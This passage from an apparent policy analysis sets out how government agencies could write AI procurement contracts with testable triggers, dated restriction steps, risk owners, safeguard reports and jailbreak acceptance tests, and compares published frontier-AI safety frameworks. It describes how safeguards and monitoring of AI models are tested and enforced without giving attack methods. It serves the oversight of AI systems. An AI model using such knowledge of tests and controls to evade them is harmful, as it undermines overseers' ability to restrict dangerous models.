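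The same presumption should apply to a test that nobody ran. Otherwise, a developer that expects a bad result is better off missing the deadline. Each result should expire after a set period, or as soon as the developer changes the model, and an expired result should count as a test that was not run.

Tests can also stop being informative when their answers leak onto the internet and end up in training data, because a model can then score well from memory. A developer whose model scores high will be tempted to blame such a leak, and may be right. The contract could let the developer retest the model on unpublished tasks held by the government, while the response stays in force.

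Anthropic objects more broadly to fixing tests in advance. In 2024 it replaced "prespecified evaluations" with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It did so because a fixed test may miss new risks or be too strict, and because the best tests Anthropic had were changing often. By 2026 it had also decided that listing the controls for future models was "overly rigid".

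These reasons are strong for a policy covering all of a company's future models, but weaker for a one-year contract for a single model, especially if the officer can approve a better test. The danger of missing new risks remains, and a narrow trigger makes it worse, because a developer could meet every term while its model became dangerous in a way nobody had tested. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), suggests that some triggers may have to depend on how people use a model or on incident reports. An agency could add a trigger of that kind, such as a confirmed case of someone using the model to break into a real network.

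### A worked example

Suppose an agency buys access to a hosted model and worries that someone could use it to break into computer networks. Its experts choose a test of 40 hacking tasks, allow the model one attempt at each, and set the trigger at a 20% success rate. The model solves five tasks, or 12.5%.

The 40 tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks that the experts might have chosen. On a different 40, the same model might solve three or nine. Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For the upper end of an "exact" 95% interval (the Clopper–Pearson method), they ask how high the true rate *p* could be before a score of five or fewer became very unlikely, meaning a probability of 2.5%. They solve this equation for *p*, adding up the terms for *k* = 0 to 5:

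> Σ C(40, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(40 − k) = 0.025

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* tasks out of 40. The upper end of the range is 26.8%. The lower end is 4.2%, the rate at which a score of five or more would have a probability of 2.5%. The model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere in that range, part of which is above the limit.

The agency therefore has to decide whether to compare the observed rate (the point estimate) or the upper end of the interval with 20%. The table compares the two rules for the 40-task test and for a 200-task test with the same observed rate.

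| Tasks solved | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval | Does the observed rate reach 20%? | Does the upper end reach 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 40 | 12.5% | About 4% to 27% | No | Yes |
| 25 of 200 | 12.5% | About 8% to 18% | No | No |

The observed-rate rule is simple, but its result depends too much on chance. With 40 tasks, a model whose true rate is exactly 20% would score below the limit about 44% of the time. A developer that ran the test three times on fresh tasks and reported only the lowest score would have a passing score to report about 82% of the time. Under the upper-end rule, that model's chance of passing in a single run is less than 1%. Whichever rule the agency picks, the contract should require the developer to report every run.

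The upper-end rule is stricter than its wording suggests. With 40 tasks, the duty applies once the model solves three (7.5%). A model with a true rate of 10%, half the limit, would reach that score about 78% of the time, so the agency would lose access to many models well below the limit. With 200 tasks, the duty applies from 29 solved (14.5%), and the same model would trigger it only about 3% of the time. The developer can avoid most false alarms by running a larger test, which the agency should want. The test needs at least 17 tasks, because with 16 the upper end would be above 20% even if the model solved none.

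The contract must also name the statistical method. If the model solves three of 40 tasks, the exact method gives an upper end of 20.4%, which is over the limit. Another common method, the Wilson interval, gives 19.9%, which is under it. Drafters can prevent this dispute, and spare the officer the statistics, by doing the calculation before award and writing the answer into the clause:

> The trigger occurs if the model solves 3 or more of the 40 tasks in the test named in Attachment A, or if the contracting officer has no valid result on a date when one is due.

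The calculation accounts only for chance in which tasks were sampled. It assumes the tasks were drawn independently, so if a set of 40 consists of eight tasks in five slightly different versions each, the result is much less certain than the interval implies. The calculation also cannot correct for testers who did not try hard enough. Whether capability tests predict real danger is a separate and harder problem.

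### Writing the response as dated steps

A response can be weak even when the trigger is exact. xAI promised only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", as quoted by Stelling and colleagues. The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, had the company pause "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. That wording let the company respond to a bad test result by arranging another test. A contract should let the developer run more tests, but the restriction should stay in force while it does.

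The steps below are illustrative and would suit a hosted model that the agency already uses.

| Step | Deadline | What happens | How the officer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 business days after the test run ends | The developer sends the result and the full log | Compare the date of the notice with the date in the log |
| Restriction | 3 business days after the test run ends | The developer moves the agency to an earlier model version with a valid result below the limit, or suspends access | Have the technical representative try to use the restricted model |
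| Safeguard report | 30 calendar days after the test run ends | The developer delivers evidence that its safeguards meet the control limit | Compare the report with the checklist and the result with the limit |
| Decision | 20 business days after delivery of the report | The contracting officer accepts or rejects the report in writing | The officer's own record |
| Release | Only after written acceptance | The developer restores the model | Compare the date of acceptance with the date access resumed |

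The first three deadlines run from the end of the test, which the log records automatically, so a long internal review cannot postpone them. The restriction takes effect whether or not the government has replied, so a slow agency cannot leave a dangerous model in service.

If the result arrives before the agency has received the model, the restriction is simpler because the developer only has to withhold delivery. Restricting a model the agency already depends on is more disruptive. A fallback version lets staff continue working, but the developer has to keep that version running and its test results current, and will charge for both. Without a fallback, officials may be reluctant to enforce the clause.

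The contract should provide that the government's silence never counts as acceptance of the safeguard report. It should also set a deadline, perhaps 90 days after the test, after which the agency may stop paying for the restricted model if it has not accepted a report. Without this deadline, the developer would have little reason to hurry once the agency had settled for the restricted model.

The control limit in the third step raises the same statistical problem as the trigger. Stelling and colleagues offer "jailbreak success rate must be <1%" as an example of a measurable safeguard limit. If the agency adopted this limit and required the upper end of the exact interval to be below 1%, outside testers would have to make 368 attempts without a success. If one attempt worked, the developer would need a longer test. Real attackers also learn from failure, so hundreds of similar attempts prove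 little about a new kind of attack. The contract should therefore require the testers to vary their methods.

An agency may sometimes need a restricted model urgently, for example to defend its own network during an attack. The frameworks usually address emergencies from the developer's side. METR's early proposals, as Painter describes them, included an escape clause for a developer that believes the risk from other companies' models is already so high that stopping would make matters worse. Painter wanted clearer terms for such cases. A supplier should not be able to invoke such an exception against its own customer. The contract could instead let the contracting officer lift the restriction in writing, for a stated purpose and a fixed number of days, after taking technical advice.

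### Responses beyond the product the agency buys

Withholding, suspending or replacing a model affects only the agency's own supply. Karnofsky's commitment was much broader and could require a developer to stop deploying a model to anyone, or to stop developing it. Some companies accept a version of this. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a "Critical" model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

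In 2026, OpenAI showed that a developer can slow its own training. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, an AI platform, and the first signs that Astra might be Critical, it paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It put its largest planned run on hold while it collected more evidence from smaller ones. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, though the figure varied widely. These steps were expensive, and OpenAI chose when to begin them and what evidence would justify resuming.

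Whether an agency could require such a halt through a purchase contract is less clear. A willing developer could probably agree to one, since the new Part 1 leaves room for practices that the FAR does not address. In a competition, however, the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 lets agencies impose restrictive conditions only as far as their needs require or another law authorizes. A bidder could protest that an agency buying a writing assistant has no need to control the developer's unrelated training runs. The agency would have a better case if the condition covered a successor model it expected to receive, or the systems that store the model it already uses, because a theft from those systems would affect its own security.

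Even a lawful promise to halt "all training" would be hard to enforce. The contracting officer cannot see the developer's data centers, and the developer could claim that a small experiment, a safety test or an adjustment to an older model was not training. OpenAI had good reasons to keep smaller runs going during its slowdown. The agency's leverage is also limited to what it spends. A developer that expects a new model to earn billions of dollars is unlikely to stop work on it to save a contract worth a few million. A developer that took the promise seriously would probably decline to bid.

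Anthropic objects on principle to pausing alone, arguing that if one developer stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. Its remaining promises to delay development therefore depend on its competitors. One applies when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. A contracting officer could hardly verify that condition. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. It adds that the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

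Anthropic's argument is much weaker against a restriction on the agency's own supply, because suspending one customer's access for a month does not give a careless rival the lead in AI. The argument is a reason to leave a general training halt out of the contract, but it does not justify the developer refusing the dated steps.

An agency that cares about the developer's wider conduct can still ask for information about it and reserve the right to leave. An illustrative clause might read:

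> Within 5 business days of a trigger, the contractor shall deliver a signed statement listing each training run that uses the affected model or is intended to produce its successor, and identifying which of those runs the contractor has paused. If the contractor has not paused a listed run, the government may decline to order further services under this contract.

The officer can check whether the statement arrived and has an entry for each run on the list. To find a run that the developer left off, the officer would need access to the developer's training records, which the agency would have to negotiate before award.

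## How to write owners, documents and acceptance tests

A developer can respond to a trigger on time only if someone in the company has the authority to act. The contracting officer doesn't see the response happen and has to judge it from documents. The contract therefore needs to identify that person, list the documents the developer must deliver, and state how the government will decide whether to accept them.

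### Risk owners

If a contract only requires the developer to name a Model Safety Officer, the developer can fully comply by sending a name in the first week, even if that person has no say over releases. In that case the deliverable is useless to the agency, because every later report will be signed by someone who cannot change what the company does.

Stelling and colleagues found that few published frameworks clearly assign risks to particular people, so a drafter will usually have to write these assignments from scratch. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal legislation from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require each covered developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its framework. The blueprint does not specify the officer's powers or who would act in the officer's absence.

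A clause should start with a specific risk, such as biological misuse, because "AI safety" is too broad to establish who handles it. Listing one name beside each risk makes the owner clear, and the same person can own several risks.

The owner also needs the power to stop a release. A right to "advise" or "escalate" leaves the decision with someone the contract doesn't name. Most chief executives will insist on being able to overrule the owner, and a developer might refuse to bid if the contract forbade it. The contract can instead make sure that the agency hears about it. An illustrative clause might read:

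> For each risk listed in Attachment G, the contractor shall name a risk owner and a deputy. The risk owner may refuse or suspend any release to the government because of that risk, without anyone else's consent. The deputy has the same power whenever the risk owner is unavailable. Only the contractor's chief executive may reverse a refusal or suspension, and the reversal takes effect when the contracting officer receives it in writing, with reasons. The contractor shall give 10 business days' notice before replacing a risk owner or deputy, or notice within 2 business days if either leaves unexpectedly. Within 10 business days of award, the contractor shall deliver the signed company document that grants these powers.

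The deputy matters because a restriction may be due within three business days of a test, and the owner could be on leave. The notice of replacement prevents the job from staying empty for months after an owner resigns. The chief executive's power covers only the owner's own decisions, so the chief executive should never use it to lift a restriction that the contract itself requires.

The duty still falls on the company, because the agency typically does not supervise a service contractor's staff. Under one Department of Defense work statement, *Joint Data Support Analytical Support Services to Future Force Planning* (2025), the staff are "accountable solely to the contractor", which is responsible to the government.

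An officer can check some of this authority. The signed document shows that the company granted the power, and a yearly drill would show that it works. In the drill, the risk owner suspends a government test account, the technical representative confirms that the account has stopped working, and the developer delivers the log. A drill cannot show whether the owner would use the power just before a major launch. The contract could require a record of every release the owner reviewed, but if the owner approved all 40, the officer would not know whether the releases were safe or the owner was too willing to approve them.

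### How defense contracts order documents

Ordinary contract terms are unlikely to produce useful safety documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyzed state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate and 5.3% addressed transparency. Federal contracts may do better, but their drafters also start with standard clauses, none of which requires a report on jailbreaks.

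The Department of Defense's *Acquisition and Management of Contractor-Prepared Data* (2025) sets out a detailed system for ordering documents. The work statement describes a task, such as testing a safeguard. A data item description (DID) fixes the format and content of the report on that task. The Contract Data Requirements List (CDRL) orders the report and sets its due date, recipients and inspection. Delivery can follow an event or the calendar, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contract Data Requirements List (CDRL) DD Form 1423*.

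Drafters complete the list on DD Form 1423, which has numbered blocks and was most recently revised in the Department of Defense's *Contract Data Requirements List* (2024). The table shows how a drafter might fill in the most important blocks for a report on AI safeguards.

| Block | What the drafter enters | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The data item description | One-time description in Attachment B |
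| 5 | The paragraph of the work statement that creates the work | Paragraph 3.2, safeguard testing |
| 6 | The office that reviews the document and recommends acceptance or rejection | The agency's AI security office |
| 7 | A code for inspection and acceptance | XX: the contract sets out the procedure elsewhere |
| 10 | How often the document is due | ASREQ: as required, after a stated event |
| 12 | When the first one is due | 30DATC: 30 days after test completion |
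| 16 | Remarks, including the event and the review time | Trigger in Attachment A; 20 business days for review |

A small mistake on this form can make a carefully written clause ineffective. If the drafter enters "NO" in Block 7, perhaps by copying the entry for a routine progress report, the government has ordered a document that nobody has to inspect or accept. If the drafter enters "ASREQ" in Block 10 but doesn't define the event in Block 16, the report has no clear due date.

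Bidders estimate a price for each document on the list, and they may include only costs they would not otherwise have. A developer that already keeps good test records should therefore be able to charge less for the test report than one that has to start. The agency can also see what each document costs. The Department of Defense wants its buyers to order the minimum they need, and its components can convene a review board where whoever wrote each proposed item has to defend it.

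For some critical documents, such as test plans, the drafter can require written approval before the contractor acts. Both sides then commit to the time allowed for review, and either must give notice if it can't meet it. An AI buyer should require this approval for the plan of any important safeguard test, so that an expert can point out flaws, such as attacks written only in English, before the test is run.

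The CDRL covers what the developer must deliver, while the quality assurance surveillance plan mainly sets out what the government's own staff will inspect. The contract itself must therefore give staff any access to records or systems that the plan relies on. Staff may also review drafts during the work, which helps catch misunderstandings early, but under the defense manual these informal reviews do not count as delivery.

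### What a system-safety report contains

Defense buyers already have a standard document close to what an AI buyer needs, the Safety Assessment Report. EverySpec, an online library of military standards, summarizes the active data item for it, DI-SAFT-80102C, in *Safety Assessment Report (SAR)* (2015). In the report, the contractor evaluates the safety risks of testing or operating a system and identifies its safety features, its hazards, and the precautions people should follow. The data item is three pages long, according to GlobalSpec's *Safety Assessment Report (SAR)* (2015). An older version, catalogued as PPI's *Safety Assessment Report (SAR)* (1995), also had the contractor describe the expected operating environment and any skills needed for safe use. For an AI model, those entries would cover the tools it can access and the training its users need.

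The underlying work comes from the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a standard for finding and controlling hazards in military systems, including their software. It contains numbered tasks, written as duties of the contractor, and a contract has to name the ones it wants. Four of them would transfer well to AI:

| Task | What the contractor must do | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
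| 301, safety assessment report | Report each hazard, its risk, the protective measures and the test results | Report each misuse risk and the safeguards against it |
| 303, test participation | Keep a repository of test results and incident reports, open to the government, and hand it over at the end | Keep jailbreak tests and incident records in one place |
| 304, review of changes | Examine each engineering change for new hazards | Examine each model update before release |
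| 401, safety verification | Test a protective measure if analysis or inspection cannot show that it is adequate | Attack the safeguard and count the failures |

These tasks come from the 2012 text. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a page on a defense acquisition reference site, lists a version dated September 2023, so a drafter should check the wording against that version before copying it.

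Newer defense guidance covers AI directly but is written for government testers. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in input can alter the output, many models are opaque, and developers change their systems quickly, so testers struggle to generalize from one result. The first edition leaves emerging problems with generative AI, which includes today's frontier chatbots, to later releases. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

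The guidebook's most useful advice for a drafter is that testers should confirm that a requirement is testable in principle and that someone could build a workable test program for it. "No jailbreak shall succeed" fails this check because nobody can try every possible prompt, while "No more than 3 of 200 listed attacks shall succeed" passes.

### A safeguard report drafted in full

A defense buyer who wants to add jailbreak tests to the standard safety report would have to write a one-time data item description, because under the manual a drafter may remove requirements from an existing description but may not expand it. The one-time description needs approval within the military department or defense agency. The manual does not bind civilian agencies, so they could put the same text in an attachment.

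The illustrative deliverable below fills in the safeguard report from the earlier timetable of responses to a trigger.

> 1. **Due date.** The contractor shall deliver a safeguard report, signed by the risk owner, to the contracting officer within 30 calendar days after the end of a test run that meets the trigger in Attachment A.
>
> 2. **Contents.** The report shall contain:
> (a) the model's name and version, and the date the contractor put it into service;
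> (b) each safeguard in operation, and the risk in Attachment G that it reduces;
> (c) the method, date and full result of every test of each safeguard since the last report, including failed and abandoned tests;
> (d) each known weakness, and each period in which a safeguard was not working;
> (e) for each weakness, the planned correction, the person responsible and the completion date.
>
> 3. **Records.** The contractor shall number each factual statement and cite the test log, configuration file, access log or incident record that supports it. On the day of delivery, the contractor shall place a copy of every cited record in government-controlled storage. The contractor shall give the government's reviewers access to the complete test and incident records for the same period.
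>
> 4. **Grounds for rejection.** The contracting officer may reject the report if an item in paragraph 2 is missing, if the report covers the wrong model version, if the risk owner has not signed it, or if a record is missing or does not support the statement that cites it. A truthful account of a weak safeguard is not a ground for rejection.
>
> 5. **Decision.** The contracting officer shall accept or reject the report in writing within 20 business days of delivery. A rejection shall list each defect and the correction required.
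>
> 6. **Time to correct.** The contractor shall deliver a corrected report within 10 business days of a rejection. The contracting officer shall decide on it within 10 business days.
>
> 7. **Silence.** The contracting officer may accept the report only by written notice. Silence, payment and continued use of the model are not acceptance. If the government misses a decision deadline, it may not withhold payment for the days of its delay.
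>
> 8. **Effect.** Acceptance means that the report meets paragraphs 2 and 3. It is not a finding that the safeguards are sufficient. A restriction on the model ends only when the government has accepted the report and the safeguards have passed the test in Attachment H.

Paragraph 2 requires the developer to report failed and abandoned tests so that it cannot report only its best run. The government-controlled storage in paragraph 3 follows the defense manual. When a contractor delivers data to its own repository, officials should make sure the data goes into a part the government controls, so that the contractor cannot change it afterward.

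The last sentence of paragraph 4 protects honest reporting. If an officer could reject a report for describing a weakness, the developer would have a reason to stop looking for weaknesses. ARI takes the same view in its proposal for quarterly disclosures on the automation of AI research. Developers would face no penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, but they would be penalized for knowingly false statements.

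Under paragraph 7, a late review does not count as acceptance, so an agency that never replies could withhold the developer's payment indefinitely. The sentence on late decisions addresses the payment problem, but the model stays restricted while the developer waits. A developer might reasonably ask for more, such as the right to take an overdue decision to a more senior official.

The finished report would also help attackers, so the contract should limit who can read it and how they store it. The agency may prefer to inspect the most sensitive details on the developer's premises. If it does, the clause has to require the developer to preserve the evidence there, because the officer may need it months later in a dispute.

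### Completeness, accuracy and sufficiency

An officer who receives the report has to know whether it is complete, whether its statements match the records, and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Each question needs a different method and different people. A surveillance plan for the report might assign the work as follows.

| Question | Method | Who does it | Time after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
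| Is the report complete? | Compare it with the list in paragraph 2 | Contracting officer or representative | 5 business days |
| Do its statements match the records? | Trace a random sample of statements to their sources | Technical representative and an analyst | 15 business days |
| Do the safeguards suffice? | Run a performance test and have specialists review the result | Government testers and specialists | 20 business days |

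The contracting officer can check whether a report is complete without AI expertise. For example, the officer can reject a report that omits the dates when a filter was down. Under the defense manual's inspection steps, reviewers who find a content defect report it to the contracting officer and stop inspecting, so nobody spends two weeks tracing claims in a report that will be returned.

Accuracy takes more work, and sampling keeps it manageable. Suppose the report makes 60 numbered statements and the reviewers pick 20 at random. If six of the 60 have no proper support, the chance that the sample misses all six is

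> C(40, 6) / C(60, 6) = 3,838,380 / 50,063,860 ≈ 7.7%

Here C(40, 6) is the number of ways to place the six bad statements among the 40 that nobody checked, and C(60, 6) is the number of ways to place them anywhere in the report. The reviewers would find at least one bad statement about 92% of the time. That falls to about 71% if only three statements are bad, and to a third if only one is. Sampling is therefore good at catching careless reporting throughout a document, but it often misses a single important falsehood. The plan should have reviewers check every statement about the most serious risks and sample the rest. The government should choose the sample after delivery, so that the developer cannot tidy up only the records it expects to show.

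To find incidents that the report leaves out, reviewers have to pick entries from the developer's incident log and look for them in the report. Tracing the report's statements back to records will not reveal these omissions, so paragraph 3 gives reviewers access to the complete records. Neither check would expose a forged log, though a forger would have to keep the records consistent across several systems.

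ARI similarly distinguishes compliance assurance, which examines whether a developer is following its published framework, from adequacy assurance, which examines whether the framework meets minimum federal safety standards. Government examiners would do both at first, because no healthy market of independent verifiers exists. If one develops, accredited private firms could take over much of the compliance work, but the government would always judge adequacy itself.

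In the safeguard report, completeness and accuracy are compliance checks, and sufficiency needs an adequacy judgment. ARI's division between compliance and adequacy doesn't fit the report exactly, because ARI's examiners would have federal minimum standards to compare a framework with. No such standards bind developers today, so an agency has to decide for itself how strong a safeguard must be. The division still makes sense for a contract because an outside laboratory can trace records and run tests, while a government official decides how much risk the agency will take.

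Agencies without their own testers may be able to hire them. Tradewind's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)* describes a Defense Department arrangement for AI testing that was open to orders from every federal agency. The agency should choose and pay the tester, because a tester that depends on the developer for its next job has a reason to be lenient. ARI proposes to address the same conflict by passing developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator and capping the share of a verifier's revenue from any one developer.

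Chemical plant regulation is an older example of experts judging safety documents. In Ireland, inspectors use the Health & Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) to assess reports from sites with major accident hazards. They compare each part with written criteria, then accept the report, ask for more information, or reject it if it is seriously deficient. In Britain, assessors using HSE's *Safety report assessment guidance (technical aspects)* look for "a clear link" between the protective measures and the hazards, and for evidence that the measures will prevent foreseeable failures.

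AI specialists could use both criteria almost unchanged. But under another British criterion, the site should show that its design meets "an appropriate standard", and only someone who knows chemical engineering can say what is appropriate. Written criteria make the experts' reasoning more consistent and easier to challenge, but a contracting officer still needs experts to apply them.

### When a complete report describes a poor safeguard

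A developer can deliver a complete and accurate report on a filter that blocks only half of all attacks, and the contracting officer would have to accept the report. Critics of checkable deliverables can fairly object that the agency has then bought a dangerous model with excellent paperwork. A longer checklist would not help, because the developer could satisfy it by describing the same filter in more detail.

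Acceptance tests should cover the safeguard as well as the report. Suppose experts decide that fewer than 5% of a defined class of attacks may succeed, and the testers make 200 attempts. The strict rule from the worked example requires the upper end of the exact 95% interval to be below the limit, so the safeguard passes if no more than three attempts succeed. The table shows how often safeguards of different quality would pass.

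| True share of attacks that succeed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 86% |
| 3% | About 15% |
| 5% | Less than 1% |

The test is good at stopping weak safeguards, but it also fails most of those that let through 3%, which is within the limit. A developer near the limit can ask for a larger test. An illustrative acceptance criterion for Attachment H might read:

> The safeguards pass if no more than 3 of 200 attacks obtain a prohibited answer and the model gives a usable answer to at least 190 of 200 legitimate requests. The government chooses both sets and shall use each only once. The scoring rules in this attachment define prohibited and usable answers.

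The test includes legitimate requests because a filter that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The government uses each set of prompts only once because the developer hosts the model, can see the prompts, and could adjust the filter to stop those 200 attacks and few others. The experts need to write the scoring rules before the government awards the contract, or the parties will argue over whether a half-finished set of instructions counts as a prohibited answer.

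Under Task 401 of MIL-STD-882E, the contractor must also consider induced or simulated failures. For a chatbot, testers could switch off one layer of protection and see whether the next one stops an attack. A developer that relies on a single filter might fail this test even if it passes with all its protections on.

A performance test answers only part of the objection. It measures resistance to known methods of attack, and a new one may still succeed. It also does not show how well the developer protects the model from theft. Checking that would take an attempted break-in by authorized testers or an audit of the developer's systems. Where a safety test is not feasible, Task 401 lets the contractor recommend other evidence, such as engineering analysis or simulation. A specialist would have to judge how much that evidence is worth. If specialists disagree, the agency could follow ARI, which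 would halt further development or deployment until someone resolves the dispute. In a purchase contract, the equivalent is to keep the restriction on the model.

The test also does not establish that 5% is low enough. That rate may be acceptable for a chatbot that helps with office work, but it could be far too high if each success gave someone usable instructions for a weapon. In defense programs, the government makes that decision. A department instruction defines who can accept a risk, as AcqNotes explains, and a contract that orders a safety assessment report can specify how officials will tell the contractor that they have accepted a risk. A civilian agency should name an official who understands the danger before award, so that this person can sign for the remaining risk when the contracting officer signs for the report.

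## The case for binding developers to their own published frameworks

Writing triggers, checklists and acceptance tests before award takes a lot of expert time, and most agencies would have to hire the experts. An agency could skip much of this work by adding a few sentences to the contract that name the developer's published framework and require the developer to follow it. The main weakness is that the developer wrote the framework and can change it.

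### What the agency gains

A developer knows its own models, tests and security systems better than a contracting officer does. A government drafter who has never seen how a company stores its models may require a control that doesn't fit and omit one that matters. The developer's published framework mostly describes work its staff already do, so it should charge little for promising to continue.

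One framework can serve every customer. If 20 agencies each wrote their own schedule, a developer might have to run 20 slightly different evaluations of the same model. Using the developer's standard text also fits the FAR's preference for commercial products.

The agency also avoids writing immature science into a contract. When Anthropic announced how it would comply with California law, it argued for "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can change as best practices emerge. Under a contract with a rigid deadline, Anthropic would have been in breach in 2024, when it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month interval ended. The company disclosed the delay and said the extra time had produced better tests.

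Some published duties are fairly easy to check. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year. Other passages protect a customer much less. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep its practices in line with the description or report noteworthy changes, so it could weaken the safeguard and still comply by reporting the change. Incorporating the whole framework into a contract would also bring in any of the discretionary phrases that Stelling and colleagues criticized, so the contract should list the passages that bind the developer.

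### How incorporation by reference works

Incorporation by reference makes an outside document part of a contract by naming it. Federal contracts routinely incorporate standard clauses this way, listing them by number and title without printing their text. In *Northrop Grumman Information Technology v. United States* (2008), the Federal Circuit required language that clearly identifies the document and clearly states that the contract incorporates it.

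A statement that the developer "maintains a published safety framework" would probably fail that test, because it describes the company without promising anything. A link to the developer's website is also risky, because the page may change. The contract should give the document's title, version and date, state that the document is part of the contract, and attach a complete copy.

An agency needs to choose the document carefully, because a developer may have more than one. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations and a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage, and loss of control. The voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. An agency worried about hacking could therefore name the voluntary policy,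 which is better known, and get no threshold for hacking.

The contract must also state which text prevails in a conflict. The codified clause for commercial purchases ranks the parts of a contract in nine levels. Addenda, including software licenses, rank fourth, and "other documents, exhibits, and attachments" rank eighth. If the agency only attaches the framework as an exhibit, a license that lets the developer change its service at any time could override a safety promise. The overhaul may change this ranking, so drafters should write their own into the contract.

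### California's version of the technique

California's SB 53 largely leaves the choice of safety measures to developers but legally requires them to follow the frameworks they publish. An agency would impose the same requirement by contract. The law applies this requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

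According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The document must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

- its use of national and international standards and industry best practices
- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- safeguards based on the test results
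- review of those results and safeguards before release or extensive internal use
- assessment by third parties
- updates to the framework
- security of unreleased models
- response to critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the company's own use of its models

The text passed by the California Legislature requires a developer to publish a framework that "describes" how it approaches ten subjects. A company could describe a weak approach to all ten, follow it faithfully and comply with this part of the law. But once it publishes a firm promise, that promise has legal force, because a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, so a federal customer would still need its own contract term to enforce the framework.

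Anthropic endorsed the bill, arguing that it would formalize practices that many frontier developers already followed. An earlier draft would also have required annual third-party audits of compliance from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted law does not. A federal contract could add this check by requiring the developer to deliver an auditor's report.

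A federal agency that adopts an SB 53 framework could face two problems. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so a framework built on that definition might leave out dangers created by the agency's own use of the model. Developers may also redact the published framework to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, so the agency should ask for the unredacted text.

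SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework without the state's approval. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Publication lets the public see when a developer weakens a promise, but it does not keep the old promise in force.

### Five versions of one policy

Anthropic's changelog shows how much a framework can change during a one-year contract. The company's policy page, last updated on 2 December, lists version 3.4 as current. The table draws on the changelog and, for version 3.0, on GovAI's comparison. The last column classifies each change by its effect on what Anthropic must do, and this classification sometimes differs from the company's own description.

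| Version | Change | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | Drops the implied promise to pause if safeguards are not ready | Loosened |
| | Moves protection against model theft by states into recommendations for the whole industry | Loosened |
| | Drops the promise of a full safety argument at an earlier threshold for automated research | Loosened |
| | Removes radiological and nuclear risks | Loosened |
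| | Adds regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases | Tightened |
| 3.1, 2 April | Defines the automated research threshold as a doubling of AI progress, ruling out a doubling of researchers' productivity | Clarified, in the looser direction |
| | States that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Clarified |
| | Revises how Anthropic uses internal feedback on Risk Reports | Clarified, by Anthropic's account |
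| 3.2, 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve reviewers, and requires regular briefings for it | Tightened |
| 3.3, 26 May | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| | "Refines" the rules for analyzing a model between Risk Reports | Not clear from the changelog |
| 3.4, 8 July | Adds a second comparison to the automated research threshold | Loosened |
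| | Sends fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, where all staff with regular clearance used to get them | Loosened |
| | Lets a Risk Report describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | Loosened |
| | Requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a Risk Report | Tightened |
| | Confirms that different outside reviewers may cover different sections | Clarified |

The largest losses came with version 3.0 and mostly affected future protections. GovAI notes that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

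Changes to thresholds are easier to miss. Version 3.0 set a threshold based on whether AI could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and Version 3.1 ruled that reading out. Doubling productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, so a customer who had relied on the earlier reading would have lost a trigger that might have come sooner.

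Version 3.4 then made the trigger harder to reach. The April text compared actual progress only with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The July text also compares it with the fastest sustained pace the company had seen without such help. Anthropic measures progress in multiples, so if the normal pace is a ninefold improvement per year, double that pace is two years of improvement in one, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

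Suppose the expected pace has slowed to fourfold a year but the fastest earlier pace was ninefold. The trigger is 4 × 4 = 16 times under Anthropic's April text and 9 × 9 = 81 times under the July text, so a year of twentyfold progress would meet only the April trigger. The July text also requires that the trend "seems likely" to lead to greater acceleration, whereas the April text required only that it "could".

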